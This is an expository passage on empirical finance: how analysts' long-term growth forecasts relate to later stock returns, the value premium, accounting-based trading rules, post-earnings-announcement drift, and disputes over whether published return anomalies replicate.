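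Most of these analysts work for brokerages, which publish research to attract investors' business. According to Peasnell, Yin and Lubberink, in *Analysts' stock recommendations, earnings growth and risk*, analysts generally publish forecasts of next year's earnings per share and of earnings growth over three to five years, along with a recommendation to buy, hold or sell. The Institutional Brokers' Estimate System, or IBES, surveys them every month. It has collected growth forecasts since December 1981, and defines them as the expected yearly increase in operating earnings over a company's next full business cycle.

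The industry calls this "long-term growth". Peasnell and colleagues find the term misleading because a share's price also depends on growth after the fifth year, for which analysts publish no figure. Still, the growth forecast is the longest-range forecast that analysts regularly publish.

### Betting against the favourites

In *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, La Porta (1996) ranked companies by analysts' growth forecasts and compared their later share returns. Between 1982 and 1991, shares of the companies with the lowest forecasts returned about 20 percentage points a year more than shares of those with the highest. He concluded that analysts' expectations were too extreme and that investors could profit by betting against them.

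La Porta and three other economists later extended the test by more than 20 years. In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019), they sorted American companies into ten groups by forecast growth every December from 1981 to 2015. Each group held about 236 companies on average, with equal amounts invested in each. The table compares the two extreme groups.

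| | Lowest forecasts | Highest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast growth in earnings per share, yearly | 4% | 38% |
| Change in earnings per share over the previous three years (companies profitable at the start) | −8% | +56% |
| Years since the shares began trading | 27.5 | 6.8 |
| Companies with positive earnings | 88% | 69% |
| Return over the next year | 15% | 3% |

At these rates, $1,000 invested in the lowest group and moved each December into the new lowest group would have grown to about $133,000 after 35 years, before trading costs, compared with about $2,800 in the highest group. The gap is smaller than in La Porta's original decade. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so it is probably real.

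Analysts were right that the companies with the highest growth forecasts would grow faster than the rest. Among companies that were profitable at both the start and end of the next five years, this group increased its earnings by an average of 11% a year, compared with 8% for all the others. But analysts had forecast 39% for the group. An investor who bought these shares expecting above-average growth was right about the growth, but her return was 3% a year.

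Bordalo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the days around earnings announcements. A company's announcements tended to push its share price up before it joined the highest group and to disappoint investors afterwards, especially in the first year. Companies in the lowest group showed the opposite pattern, but more weakly.

The returns of the group with the lowest forecasts are harder to explain. Its growth also fell short of analysts' modest forecasts, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that analysts are too gloomy about struggling companies. Returns also differed little among the groups with lower forecasts, so the gap between the top and bottom groups is due more to poor returns on the companies with the highest forecasts than to unusually good returns on those with the lowest. An investor could easily have avoided the companies with the highest forecasts, but to profit from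 their poor returns she would have had to sell their shares short, and shares in small, young companies are often hard to borrow.

### How rarely fast growth lasts

A forecast of 38% growth would be less surprising if many companies grew that fast. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, measured the growth of American companies selected at the end of each year from 1951 to 1997, about 2,900 a year on average. They looked at sales and two measures of profit per share, and assumed that shareholders reinvested their dividends so that companies that pay out cash could be compared with companies that keep it.

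The median company's profit grew about 10% a year over ten years. Subtracting a dividend yield of 2.5% and inflation of 4% leaves about 3.5%, almost the same as the growth of the American economy. Only about one company in ten grew faster than 18% a year for a decade, and among the largest companies one in ten grew faster than about 16%. These figures overstate growth because they leave out companies that failed to survive the decade or started it with a loss, which makes a growth rate impossible to calculate. Of the 2,900 companies, only about 1,265 survived for ten years, and some of those had started with a loss.

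Chan and colleagues then estimated how fast profits had to grow to justify share prices at the end of 1999, when companies priced at around 100 times their expected profit made up almost 12% of the market's value. Suppose such a company pays no dividends, its price-to-profit multiple falls to 20 over ten years, and investors want 10% a year. Its profits then have to grow by 29.2% a year, which only about one company in 20 had managed. If they grow by 14.7% a year, faster than at three quarters of companies, the price is justified only if the multiple takes 38 years to fall to 20.

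Rare growth is still valuable to an investor who can identify it in advance. Chan and colleagues tested whether companies had runs of good years more often than chance would produce. They found some persistence in sales growth but essentially none in profit growth, even among technology and pharmaceutical companies or companies with a long record of fast growth. Price-to-earnings and price-to-book ratios did little to separate future fast growers from slow ones. Analysts' forecasts were too optimistic and added very little predictive power.

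This result is closer than it may seem to the 11% and 8% that Bordalo and colleagues found. Their highest group did grow faster than the average of the others, but only by three points, about an eighth of the roughly 24-point difference that analysts had forecast.

### Why the forecasts go too far

Bordalo and colleagues explain the excess with a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people judge how likely something is partly by how typical it seems. For example, a doctor who sees a positive test for a rare disease is right to raise the estimated chance that the patient has it, but may forget how rare the disease is and raise the estimate too far.

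Suppose that one young company in 100 will become a giant, and that a burst of profit growth is ten times as common among future giants as among other companies. After such a burst, the true chance that a company is a future giant is about 9%. In the model, analysts multiply the true probability of each outcome by a factor that depends on how much the news has changed it, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If the bias is as strong as Bordalo and colleagues estimate, analysts would put the chance at about 45%.

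For a company's underlying profits, the same bias gives a simple rule, leaving out the slow fading of old news:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (1 + θ) × surprise

Here K is the part of a profit surprise that a rational analyst would expect to last, and θ (theta) is the strength of the bias. Bordalo and colleagues estimate K at about 0.76 and θ at 0.90. If profits come in 10% above expectations, a rational analyst would raise her estimate of underlying profits by about 7.6%. The analysts in the model raise theirs by about 14%, which is more than the surprise itself.

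The researchers estimated these numbers from profits and forecasts alone, then simulated a market in which investors share the analysts' beliefs. The lowest group returned 14.0% a year and the highest 5.4%, against 15% and 3% in the real data. Since the researchers did not use returns to fit the model, this is fairly good evidence for it. The model does less well elsewhere. Its average forecast for the highest group is only 22.5%, and it wrongly predicts that the lowest group will beat analysts' forecasts.

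Analysts initially overstate extreme growth, but apparently not because they mechanically project recent growth into the future. If they did, they would raise a forecast when profits beat expectations and lower it only after bad news. Instead, over the following year, they cut their long-term forecasts for the highest group by 2.6 points on average, and did so even for companies that had beaten expectations. They raised forecasts for the lowest group by 0.6 points, whatever the news. Analysts seem to know that extreme growth fades.

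This evidence also bears on the defence of Cisco's price in 2000, which was that investors had paid for an average of many possible futures, including a few spectacular ones. Nobody can tell from one company whether that average was reasonable, but Bordalo and colleagues counted the spectacular successes among more than 200 companies a year. The group with the highest growth forecasts contained more of them than other groups, as the defence implies, but far fewer than analysts expected.

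### High forecasts and rising forecasts

High growth forecasts tend to precede low returns, while a rise in a forecast tends to come with a rise in the price, which rewards people who already own the shares. Da and Warachka (2011), in *The disparity between long-term and short-term forecasted earnings growth*, found strong price reactions to revisions in long-term forecasts between 1983 and 2006. They also cite earlier work in which these revisions moved prices more than revisions to short-term forecasts did.

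The error that tends to follow a forecast revision depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Bordalo and colleagues found some evidence that analysts revise their profit forecasts for the next year or two too little, so good news tends to follow an increase. They also found that analysts overreact when revising forecasts of long-term growth. When analysts had raised a company's growth forecast by 10 points over three years, its growth over the next four years fell short of the new forecast by about 2.8 points more than it otherwise would have. Because such errors are predictable, researchers have tried to correct them statistically.

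Da and Warachka found a way to profit from the difference between analysts' short-term and long-term growth forecasts. In their sample, buying shares with low long-term forecasts and selling shares with high ones earned nothing after adjusting for risk. So they compared each company's long-term forecast with the growth analysts expected in the current year, relative to other companies in its industry. If analysts expect a poor year followed by excellent long-term growth, they may have lowered their forecast for the year in response to bad news but not yet lowered their long-term forecast.

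Companies that analysts expected to have a poor year but strong long-term growth returned 0.27% less in the next month than their risk would justify. Companies expected to have a good year but poor long-term growth returned 0.21% more. Buying the second group and selling the first earned about 4% a year after adjusting for risk, more than the trading costs. Analysts later revised their long-term forecasts in the expected direction, so the profit came from predicting what analysts would believe next, as it did for the investor in the earlier simulation who knew which forecasts were about to change.

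An analyst can revise a long-term forecast months late and still revise it too much over several years. Da and Warachka point out that the average analyst's career lasts about four years, so many have left the profession before anyone can check a five-year forecast.

### Why have value stocks earned more?

These results are relevant to the earlier question of why *value stocks*, which have low prices relative to profits or book value (a company's assets minus its debts, as recorded in its accounts), have earned more than *growth stocks*, which have high ones. The extra return may be a reward for risk, or it may arise because investors expect too much of growth stocks and too little of value stocks.

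In 1993 Fama and Kenneth French built the risk explanation into a model that is now standard. It treats the difference in return between value and growth stocks as the reward for a separate risk, in addition to the risk of the whole market. Penman and Reggiani support this explanation in *Returns to Buying Earnings and Book Value*, using arithmetic similar to the constant-growth formula. If investors expect no growth except from reinvested profits, a company's profit divided by its price equals the required return, so a cheap share is one on which investors require a higher return. Expected growth lowers that ratio and complicates the comparison. Penman and Reggiani find that the ratios of profit to price and book value to price together predict returns in a way consistent with rational pricing of risk.

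Economists have struggled to connect the value premium to a tangible risk such as bankruptcy. When Bordalo and colleagues sorted shares by growth forecasts, they found that the highest group moved more with the market than the lowest group and did worse in market downturns. Investors should therefore have demanded a higher return for holding the highest group, but they earned a lower one, 3%.

The lowest group's extra return remains after adjusting for the original three Fama–French factors, but it is no longer statistically significant once the researchers also control for profitability, or for the tendency of low-beta shares to do well. Da and Warachka similarly found that the value premium accounts for much of the variation in returns across groups. Because of the joint-hypothesis problem, these adjustments do not settle whether the shares were mispriced. If the value premium is a reward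 for risk, investors earned no excess return by betting against analysts, but if it is a mistake in prices, the adjustment removed the mistake that the test was meant to detect.

### Returns calculated from expectations

Forecast surveys offer a way round this, because they measure something that economists otherwise have to assume. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2025), in *Finance without exotic risk*, calculate what each share would have returned if required returns were the same for every company and only surprises differed. They call this the *expectations-based return*:

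expectations-based return = common required return + (actual growth − forecast growth) + changes in forecasts of later growth

The terms come from Campbell and Shiller's formula, in which changes in forecasts of distant years count slightly less. Suppose value stocks return 12% a year, growth stocks return 8%, and the common required return is 10%. In an efficient market, good and bad surprises should cancel out over a long period, so both groups would have an expectations-based return of about 10%, and the four-point gap would have to come from risk. If value stocks instead regularly did better than forecast and growth stocks regularly did worse, their expectations-based returns would be 12% and 8%, and risk would explain none of the gap.

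Bordalo and colleagues regressed the actual gap on the expectations-based gap, which should have a coefficient of one, and treated the constant as the reward for risk. Expectations-based returns were higher for value stocks than for growth stocks, and the difference accounted for the whole average value premium over periods from one month to five years. Surprises also explained much of the premium's movement from one period to the next. The same method accounted for a large part of the extra returns on small companies, companies that invest little and recent winners, the momentum shares that Fama described as an embarrassment to market efficiency. It also accounted for some of the extra return on profitable companies.

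These calculations assume that each group's required return never changes, so the researchers also ran a test that allows it to vary. In the constant-growth formula, a share's price-dividend ratio determines the gap between its required return and its expected growth. So for a given ratio, higher expected growth should mean higher returns, and for a given expected growth, a higher ratio should mean lower returns.

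In the data on value and growth stocks, prices relative to fundamentals did not predict returns once the researchers included analysts' forecasts. The forecasts predicted returns strongly, and higher expected long-term growth preceded lower returns. Changes in the return investors require cannot explain that pattern if the forecasts are rational. This seems to be the strongest result in the paper because it does not depend on knowing how much return investors required.

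*Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2023), by the same economists, tests whether growth forecasts predict returns for the whole American market. It averages long-term forecasts for S&P 500 companies, giving more weight to larger companies, and compares the average with later returns. High forecasts preceded low returns, and between 1981 and 2015 the forecasts explained 25% of the variation in returns over the following five years. Forecasts of next year's earnings growth explained at most 3%. The 25% figure is uncertain because the sample contains only about eight separate five-year periods, one of which includes the collapse of the technology boom.

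If the result holds, it suggests an answer to the dispute over what moves the market besides dividend news. Bordalo and colleagues found that much of the power of price–dividend ratios to predict returns comes from the unwinding of excessive long-term forecasts. Surveys cast doubt on the rational alternative, that investors accept lower returns in good times, because investors say they expect high returns in booms. That alternative also requires the risk premium to rise in bad times, and *IBES and Market Returns* cites work that found no sign of this in people's own expectations.

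### Do analysts speak for investors?

Using forecasts this way requires analysts' beliefs to resemble those of the investors who set prices, and critics have several reasons to doubt that they do.

Analysts may work out their growth forecasts from the share price. Suppose investors expect a company's dividend to grow 6% a year, require an 8% return and pay $100 for a share that will pay $2 next year. If they then decide the company is safer and require only 7.5%, the price rises to about $133. An analyst who still assumes 8% and works backwards from the new price will report that expected growth has risen to 6.5%. Growth then comes in at 6%, so the forecast looks too high, and shareholders earn 7.5% a year instead of 8%. An economist could take this as evidence that investors were too optimistic, although they had made no mistake.

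This could explain some of the evidence but probably not most of it. Investors would have had to knowingly accept returns of about 3% a year on the shares with the highest forecasts, which were riskier than average by the usual measures. In the study of the whole market, growth forecasts still predicted returns after the researchers controlled for price ratios, and the forecasts still responded to news about profits after they controlled for recent returns. The 2025 paper shows that its tests remain valid as long as analysts don't take their forecasts entirely from prices. Copying from prices would also make price ratios better predictors of returns, but in the data the ratios didn't predict returns.

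Analysts' price targets are also evidence against the objection. A sensible analyst who learned from prices would treat a price rise as partly a sign of faster growth and partly a sign that investors now require a lower return, so her high growth forecasts should go with low expected returns. In the 2019 study, shares with higher growth forecasts had higher expected returns, as implied by the price targets. The correlation was weak, at 0.23, but the objection predicts a negative one.

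Critics also suspect that employers influence the forecasts, since a brokerage may want to sell services to the companies its analysts cover. Analysts are too optimistic on average, even about the companies they like least. If the bias were the same for every company, it would not affect the ranking and would cancel out when researchers compare value stocks with growth stocks. The 2023 paper also takes the median forecast and uses only S&P 500 companies, which brokerages routinely cover. In December 2018, the median company in the index had 19 analysts, compared with four for other companies.

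These precautions work less well for comparisons between companies. Young, fast-growing companies raise more money, so they offer banks more business. If analysts inflate forecasts for these companies more than for others, and investors allow for it, the expectations-based return would exaggerate how disappointed owners of growth stocks were. But then the companies' share prices should not have fallen when results came out, and Bordalo and colleagues found that the announcements did disappoint the market. Investors therefore seem to have been too optimistic as well, though the long-term forecasts may overstate their optimism by some unknown amount.

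Investors' trading suggests that they pay attention to analysts. Da and Warachka found that revisions to long-term forecasts prompted trading even when the revisions were predictable, so investors had evidently not anticipated them. Peasnell and colleagues cite a 2012 study which found that prices react more strongly to a change in recommendation when a long-term growth forecast accompanies it.

A 2004 study by Mark Bradshaw found that analysts recommend shares more strongly when they forecast faster long-term growth, although high growth forecasts tend to precede low returns. Peasnell and colleagues built on this study using American data from 1995 to 2012. They found that some analysts appeared to consider risk and to allow for growth after the fifth year, when profits tend to drift back towards normal. These analysts' recommendations earned significantly higher abnormal returns than those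 of other analysts.

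## Historical tests: trading on published accounts

If the market is efficient in the semi-strong sense, a trading rule based only on companies' published accounts should earn no excess return. Researchers have tested many such rules on past data, and some would have earned large excess returns.

### How the tests work

Suppose a researcher thinks investors overlook companies whose sales are growing faster than their inventories. She calculates the difference between the two growth rates from each company's annual accounts and ranks the companies by it. She then simulates a *long-short portfolio*, which buys the top tenth of the shares and sells borrowed shares of the bottom tenth, so it earns the difference between their returns. Market-wide movements mostly cancel out because they affect both groups. A year later she ranks the companies again.

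To avoid look-ahead bias, the researcher has to wait until the accounts are public before trading on them, which may mean March for a year that ends in December. She also has to include companies that later went bankrupt, which some databases leave out.

Luck is harder to rule out, because a researcher who tries enough ratios will find one that happened to work. *Fundamental Analysis and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2017) combines 240 accounting items with 76 ways of turning each into a ratio, making 18,240 possible signals. If none of them had any value, about 900 would still pass the usual statistical test, because a worthless signal passes it by chance one time in 20. After allowing for this, the researchers still found that many signals predicted returns.

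A return that passes these checks may still be compensation for risk, or smaller than the cost of earning it. To separate risk from mispricing, researchers look at the timing of the profits. Profits that reward a steady risk should build up fairly evenly, while profits from a mispricing should come mainly when news exposes the mistake, such as the company's next earnings report.

### Predicting the direction of profits

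Ou and Penman (1989), in *Financial Statement Analysis and the Prediction of Stock Returns*, tested whether accounts could predict the direction of next year's profit, and whether prices already reflected the prediction. They took 68 measures from textbooks, such as the ratio of inventory to total assets, and deliberately had no theory about which would work. A statistical procedure picked out the measures that had preceded rising profits and combined them into one number:

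Pr = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

The x's are the accounting measures and the b's are their estimated weights. Pr is the estimated probability that earnings per share will rise next year by more than their recent average change.

Ou and Penman estimated the weights from accounts for 1965 to 1972 and applied them to accounts for 1973 to 1977. They then estimated new weights from the 1973 to 1977 accounts and applied those to accounts for 1978 to 1983. The two versions used 16 and 18 measures and had only six in common, but they agreed about 79% of the time on whether a company's profits would rise or fall.

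Three months after each company's financial year ended, the simulated investor bought the share if Pr was above 0.6 and sold it short if Pr was 0.4 or less. She ignored the 44% of companies in between and held her positions for two years. About 66% of the predictions she traded on were right. The table compares her returns with those of an investor who traded the same companies but knew which way profits would go. Each figure is the return on the shares bought minus the return on the shares sold short, before trading costs.

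| Time held | Perfect foresight | Ou and Penman's forecasts | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14.1% | 3.6% | 25% |
| 12 months | 23.7% | 8.3% | 35% |
| 24 months | 26.5% | 14.5% | 55% |
| 36 months | 28.4% | 20.8% | 73% |

Companies end their financial years in different months, so nobody could have traded exactly this portfolio. For companies with December year-ends, whose shares an investor could have bought or sold every April 1, the two-year return was 12.6%, or roughly 6% a year.

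Someone who is right 66% of the time should capture about a third of what perfect foresight earns, if her gains and losses are of similar size. Ou and Penman's investor came close to this, capturing 35% in the first year. In the second year she earned another 6 percentage points, while an investor with perfect foresight earned less than 3, because the profits he had foreseen were public by then. Her extra return must have come from something other than predicting the first year's profits.

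Ou and Penman suggest that their measure also predicts profits further ahead, as they had found it did for about three years. The other possibility is that the shares they bought were riskier. The companies tended to be smaller, with more debt and lower share prices relative to book value, much like value stocks. When Ou and Penman compared each share with those of similar-sized companies, the two-year return fell from 14.5% to 9.1%, which is 35% of the perfect-foresight return measured the same way. Almost all of the remaining return came from the shares sold short.

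They offered several arguments against the risk explanation. The two groups moved with the market to about the same extent, both before and after the accounts came out. The favoured shares had also done much worse than the others over the previous two years, so the two groups would have had to swap levels of risk just when the accounts appeared. And when companies published their accounts, shares with high scores rose relative to those with low scores. If investors had learned from the ratios that a company was risky, its price should have fallen.

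The measure did badly at the end of the sample. Recession had pushed many companies into losses, and the measure was good at predicting which would recover. But 193 companies that made losses in fiscal 1983 and then improved their profits returned 28% less over two years than other companies of similar size. An investor could have predicted the direction of profits correctly at every one of them and still lost a lot of money.

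### The case that it was risk

Holthausen and Larcker (1992), in *The prediction of stock returns using financial statement information*, tested the strategy on later years and found that it performed poorly after 1983. They also trained a similar model to predict directly which shares would beat the market over the next 12 months, without first forecasting profits. Trading on its predictions earned an excess return of 4.3% to 9.5% a year between 1978 and 1988, depending on how they measured excess returns.

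This looks like a better strategy but is weaker evidence of mispricing. Ou and Penman had considered predicting returns directly but decided against it, because ratios that predict returns may just identify risky companies, from which investors require higher returns. A ratio that predicts profits could at least plausibly be related to the share price for reasons other than risk.

Two other papers from 1992 questioned Ou and Penman's risk adjustment. Anthony Greig found that their measure no longer predicted returns after he controlled more strictly for company size. Thomas Stober found that the gap between the two groups kept widening for up to six years, which is a long time for investors to overlook published accounts. Ou and Penman's data suggested that the gap nearly stopped growing after three years, which is hard to reconcile with Stober's result.

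*The earnings-price anomaly* (Ball, 1992) reviews both kinds of evidence that public accounting information predicts returns. Ray Ball, who co-wrote the Ball and Brown study, attributes the slow reaction to profit announcements either to inefficiency or to high costs of acquiring and processing information. He thinks the returns to strategies based on ratios more likely reflect poor measurement of the required return. That seems fair for Ou and Penman's second and third years. Their first-year return is harder to explain this way because it is about as large as their success in forecasting profits would produce, although some of it came from small companies too.

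### Prices that keep moving after the news

The slow reaction that Ball mentions is *post-earnings-announcement drift*, the tendency of prices to keep moving in the direction of an earnings surprise after it is public. Ball and Brown noticed it in 1968, and the accounting researchers Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas measured it closely in 1989.

For each quarterly announcement, Bernard and Thomas compared a company's profit with a forecast based on the same quarter in earlier years. They divided the difference, or surprise, by the usual size of surprises at that company, so 20 cents a share counted for more at a steady company than at an erratic one. They then sorted the announcements into ten groups by these scaled surprises and followed the shares for the next 60 trading days, about three months. Relative to companies of similar size, the group with the best surprises gained about 2% and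 the group with the worst lost about 2%. Earning that 4% difference every quarter would return about 17% a year before trading costs.

Kothari, Schonberger and colleagues repeated the exercise for 1975 to 2023 in *Online Appendix to “The First Half-Century of Empirical Capital Markets Research”* and presented their results alongside the original ones.

| Companies and study | Worst surprises | Best surprises | Gap |
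|---|---|---|---|
| All, Bernard and Thomas | −2.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| All, 1975–2023 | −1.5% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| Large, Bernard and Thomas | −1.8% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Large, 1975–2023 | −0.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Small, Bernard and Thomas | −3.5% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Small, 1975–2023 | −3.5% | 4.1% | 7.6% |

The drift looks almost unchanged for companies as a whole, but among large companies it is about a third of its earlier size. The newer period includes most of the years that Bernard and Thomas studied, so the drift among large companies must have been even smaller in recent decades, if the two studies define large companies similarly.

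Bernard and Thomas doubted that risk could explain the drift. They thought investors failed to see what one quarter's profit implied for the next. If a company earns more this quarter than in the same quarter last year, it will probably do so again next quarter. An investor who expects next quarter's profit only to match that of the same quarter last year will therefore be surprised twice by the same improvement.

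This explanation predicts when the drift should occur, and Bernard and Thomas (1990) found that it occurred roughly then. Between 25% and 30% of it came in the three-day windows around later earnings announcements, which make up only about 5% of trading days. *Why Has PEAD Declined Over Time?* (Kettell, McInnis and Zhao, 2022) reports that the price movements at those announcements also matched, in direction and size, the usual relation between profit changes in successive quarters. A reward for steady risk would not be concentrated around earnings announcements, so the drift is better evidence of a pricing mistake than Ou and Penman's returns are.

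The drift could still be a pricing mistake that nobody could profit from. Bernard and Thomas thought that trading costs might use up the gain for small investors. Chordia, Goyal and colleagues, in *Liquidity and Post Earnings Announcement Drift*, found that buying shares with the best earnings surprises and selling those with the worst earned 2.43% a month among the shares that were hardest to trade and only 0.04% among the easiest. They estimated that trading costs would have used up 70 to 100% of the profits. By Jensen's definition, which allows for such costs, a market with this much drift could be close to efficient.

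### Has the drift disappeared?

Martineau (2022), in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, measured surprises against analysts' forecasts and split the American data by period and company size. He separated *microcaps*, companies whose market value would place them in the smallest fifth of the New York Stock Exchange, from larger companies. The table gives the gap between the tenth of announcements with the best surprises and the tenth with the worst. The figures are approximate because they are nine times his estimate for moving up one tenth.

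| Period | Larger companies, at the announcement | Larger companies, rest of the 60 days | Microcaps, at the announcement | Microcaps, rest of the 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1990 | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2001–2005 | 7% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| 2006–2010 | 11% | −1% | 9% | 3% |
| 2016–2019 | 11% | −2% | 9% | 2% |

In the 1980s, more than half of the price movement at larger companies came after the announcement. By 2006, all of it came at the announcement. For microcaps, the drift persisted until later years and became too small to distinguish from zero only after 2016. Martineau also found that prices moved less before announcements than they used to, so the immediate reaction didn't grow by absorbing that earlier movement.

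Ball and Brown take nearly the opposite view. They found drift in every country in their newer data, and write that traders did not remove it after their original results were published. But the two positions conflict less than the titles and slogans suggest.

Ball and Brown's American figure is an average over almost half a century, so it combines decades of strong drift with a decade of little drift. They also measure news by the change in profit instead of against analysts' forecasts, which adds thousands of companies that no analyst follows, most of them microcaps. Martineau used a similar measure, comparing each quarter's profit with the same quarter a year before. He too found that microcaps still drifted, although since 2016 the drift had lasted no more than five days. At larger companies, drift on this measure had disappeared by the 1990s. Finally, Ball and Brown follow prices for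 180 days, long enough to include more of the later announcements at which drift tends to occur.

Martineau's data are American, so they do not contradict the results from other countries. The drift that Ball and Brown found in places such as Indonesia and the Philippines may well continue.

Faster trading is the usual explanation for the decline. UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?* mentions the switch from fractions to decimals in American share prices and a 2005 regulation that encouraged high-frequency trading. Kettell and colleagues propose instead that earnings surprises have become worse at predicting future profits. One-off items such as write-offs have become more common in accounts, and listed companies have become less stable. A company with an extreme surprise is now less likely to have another one next quarter, so investors who ignore the link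 between quarters are surprised less.

Kettell and colleagues found that the long-short return had fallen to about zero by the end of their 1974 to 2020 sample. Once they allowed for the weaker link between successive earnings surprises, the downward trend was less than half as steep and no longer statistically significant. Drift in the first few days after an announcement had grown stronger. If this is right, investors may be no better at interpreting profits than they were in 1989, and may only be losing less money from the same mistake.

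*The Role of Matching in Detecting Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift* supports this reading. A company that writes off a failed acquisition reports a lower net profit, but the write-off usually won't recur and does not affect its operating profit. From 2000 to 2012, a strategy that sorted companies by surprises in net profit earned an average of 2.06% over three months, compared with 3.29% for one that used surprises in operating profit. These figures are averages over the whole period and include small companies, so they don't contradict Martineau's results for larger ones.

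### When profitable companies were good investments

Robert Novy-Marx found that the level of a company's profit, like changes in it, could predict returns. In *The Other Side of Value* (2013), he ranked American companies by *gross profitability*, which is sales minus the cost of the goods sold, divided by total assets. Between 1963 and 2010, the most profitable fifth returned 0.31% a month more than the least profitable fifth, even though its shares were more expensive relative to book value. After he adjusted for the market, size and value factors, the gap was 0.52% a month.

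The adjustment widens the gap because the profitable companies were mostly growth stocks, which tend to have lower returns. The comparison is clearer at a fixed price. Two equally risky companies might each cost $100 a share and pay out all their profits, which never grow. If one earns $8 a share and the other $10, their shareholders earn 8% and 10% a year. In an efficient market, the second share would cost $125 and also return 8%. So if investors pay the same price for more profit, either they have made a mistake or the more profitable company is riskier.

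This is compatible with good companies not always being good investments. Novy-Marx's profitable companies did well as investments because their higher share prices did not fully offset the advantage of their profitability, whereas Cisco's price in March 2000 was too high for that. An investor who selects companies by profitability also has to consider how much of it is already in the price, and Novy-Marx found that ranking companies on both profitability and cheapness worked better than ranking on either alone.

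Whether the profitable companies earned an excess return depends on the model of risk. In 2015 Fama and French added a profitability factor to their model, and under the new model much of Novy-Marx's gap becomes part of the required return. It isn't obvious why profitable companies should be riskier, since they are presumably less likely to fail. The valuation arithmetic that Fama and French used to justify the factor holds whether or not prices are rational, so adding the factor does not show that investors regard these companies as risky.

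Drift may also explain the result, because companies with high profits are often those whose profits have recently risen. *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift and the Return Predictability of Earnings Levels* reports that gross profitability, operating profitability and net income all stop earning significant abnormal returns after an adjustment for recent changes in earnings. If drift is the explanation, the return to profitability should have shrunk as drift did. *The Role of Matching* found that the return to ranking companies by net profit fell by about half from before 1990 to after 2000, but the return to ranking them by operating profit held up much better, which is some evidence that the two effects are separate.

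### What happens after publication

David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined whether such patterns continue after researchers publish them. Their paper, *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), used 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict share returns. For each variable, they compared the long-short return in three periods: the years the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication.

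Returns were 26% lower in the middle period than in the original one, and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that earned 10% a year in the original data would on average have earned 7.4% before publication and 4.2% after it. The first decline came before journal publication and gives an upper limit on how much of the original return was luck, because traders who found the pattern themselves or saw a draft may have caused some of it. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further decline, 32% of the original return, to investors learning of the pattern from the research and trading on it.

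Their explanation fits the finding that the returns survived best among shares that are expensive or risky to trade. But part of the decline may have another cause, because publication dates cluster in the years when trading was becoming cheaper. Kettell and colleagues cite a 2014 study of 12 well-known patterns, ten of which weakened between 1976 and 2011.

Drift does not fit either view well. Ball and Brown reported it in 1968, and it was still strong more than 15 years later, so publication alone did not remove it. The decline after 2000 came when traders could act on the news quickly and cheaply, and perhaps also because the news had become less informative. Either way, an investor who found the original pattern in old data could not have told from those data when it would stop.

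### Do the patterns exist at all?

Researchers have published hundreds of patterns like these, and they disagree about how many are real. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang rebuilt 452 of them for *Replicating Anomalies* (2020). They weighted each share by its company's market value and set the boundaries between groups using only companies on the New York Stock Exchange, so that tiny companies had little effect on the results. Under these rules, 65% of the patterns failed the usual test, a *t-statistic* of at least 1.96. The t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error. When they raised the threshold to 2.78 to allow for the number of patterns tested, 82% failed.

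Microcaps are the main reason for the failures. According to Hou and colleagues' figures, which Martineau quotes, microcaps make up 60.7% of listed American companies but only 3.2% of the market's value. A study that invests the same amount in every company is therefore mostly a study of microcaps. A large investor could not copy it, because her trades would move prices.

Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen reached a very different number in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), judging that about 82% of the 153 patterns they studied replicated. They also found that most of the patterns held up in data from 93 countries. Kelly and Pedersen have an interest in the answer because they work with AQR, the investment firm that published *Bubble Logic* and sells funds based on patterns of this kind, but readers can check their reasoning.

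Much of the difference comes from choices made before any statistical testing. Jensen and colleagues left out some variables that Hou and colleagues had counted but that nobody had originally claimed would predict returns. They also judged a pattern by its return after adjusting for market movements, not by its raw return. This matters for strategies such as buying steady shares and selling volatile ones, which lose money when the market rises and can look worthless without the adjustment. And they limited the weight of the largest companies, which would otherwise dominate the portfolios.

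Jensen and colleagues also used a *Bayesian* method, which combines the evidence on each pattern with a prior belief and with the evidence on similar patterns. Suppose ten closely related measures of profitability each have a t-statistic of 1.8. Each fails the usual significance test on its own, but together they make it more likely that profitability predicts returns, although less so than ten independent results would, because the measures overlap. The method also lowers the estimate for a pattern with a very high return and no similar patterns to support it, because that return was probably luck. Hou and colleagues become more suspicious with each additional pattern that researchers test, whereas Jensen and colleagues can treat it as further evidence.

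Researchers disagree less about whether the original calculations were right. Those who rebuild the published portfolios as first described, including tiny companies, get nearly all of the original results. The disagreement is mostly about whether results that depend on tiny companies should count, and how strict the standard of evidence should be. Neither study settles whether the patterns that survive are mispricing or rewards for risk, and a pattern that replicates perfectly before trading costs can still earn nothing after them.

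The same argument arose again over drift in 2025. UCLA Anderson Review describes two new papers that found drift still exists, one with a t-statistic of about 14. Neither had removed microcaps. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, a finance professor at UCLA, recalculated the other paper's drift strategy with American data from February 2001 to December 2024. The t-statistic was 2.18 with all companies included, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 1.43 without microcaps.

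The difference between those two numbers is not large, and a t-statistic of 1.43 does not rule out drift among larger companies. The strategy also measured surprises by how prices moved around the announcement instead of by reported profits, so it did not test quite the same drift that Bernard and Thomas studied. But an investor would have had to earn any profit from it largely in companies that together make up about 3% of the market.

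## Machine forecasts: better earnings predictions and their returns

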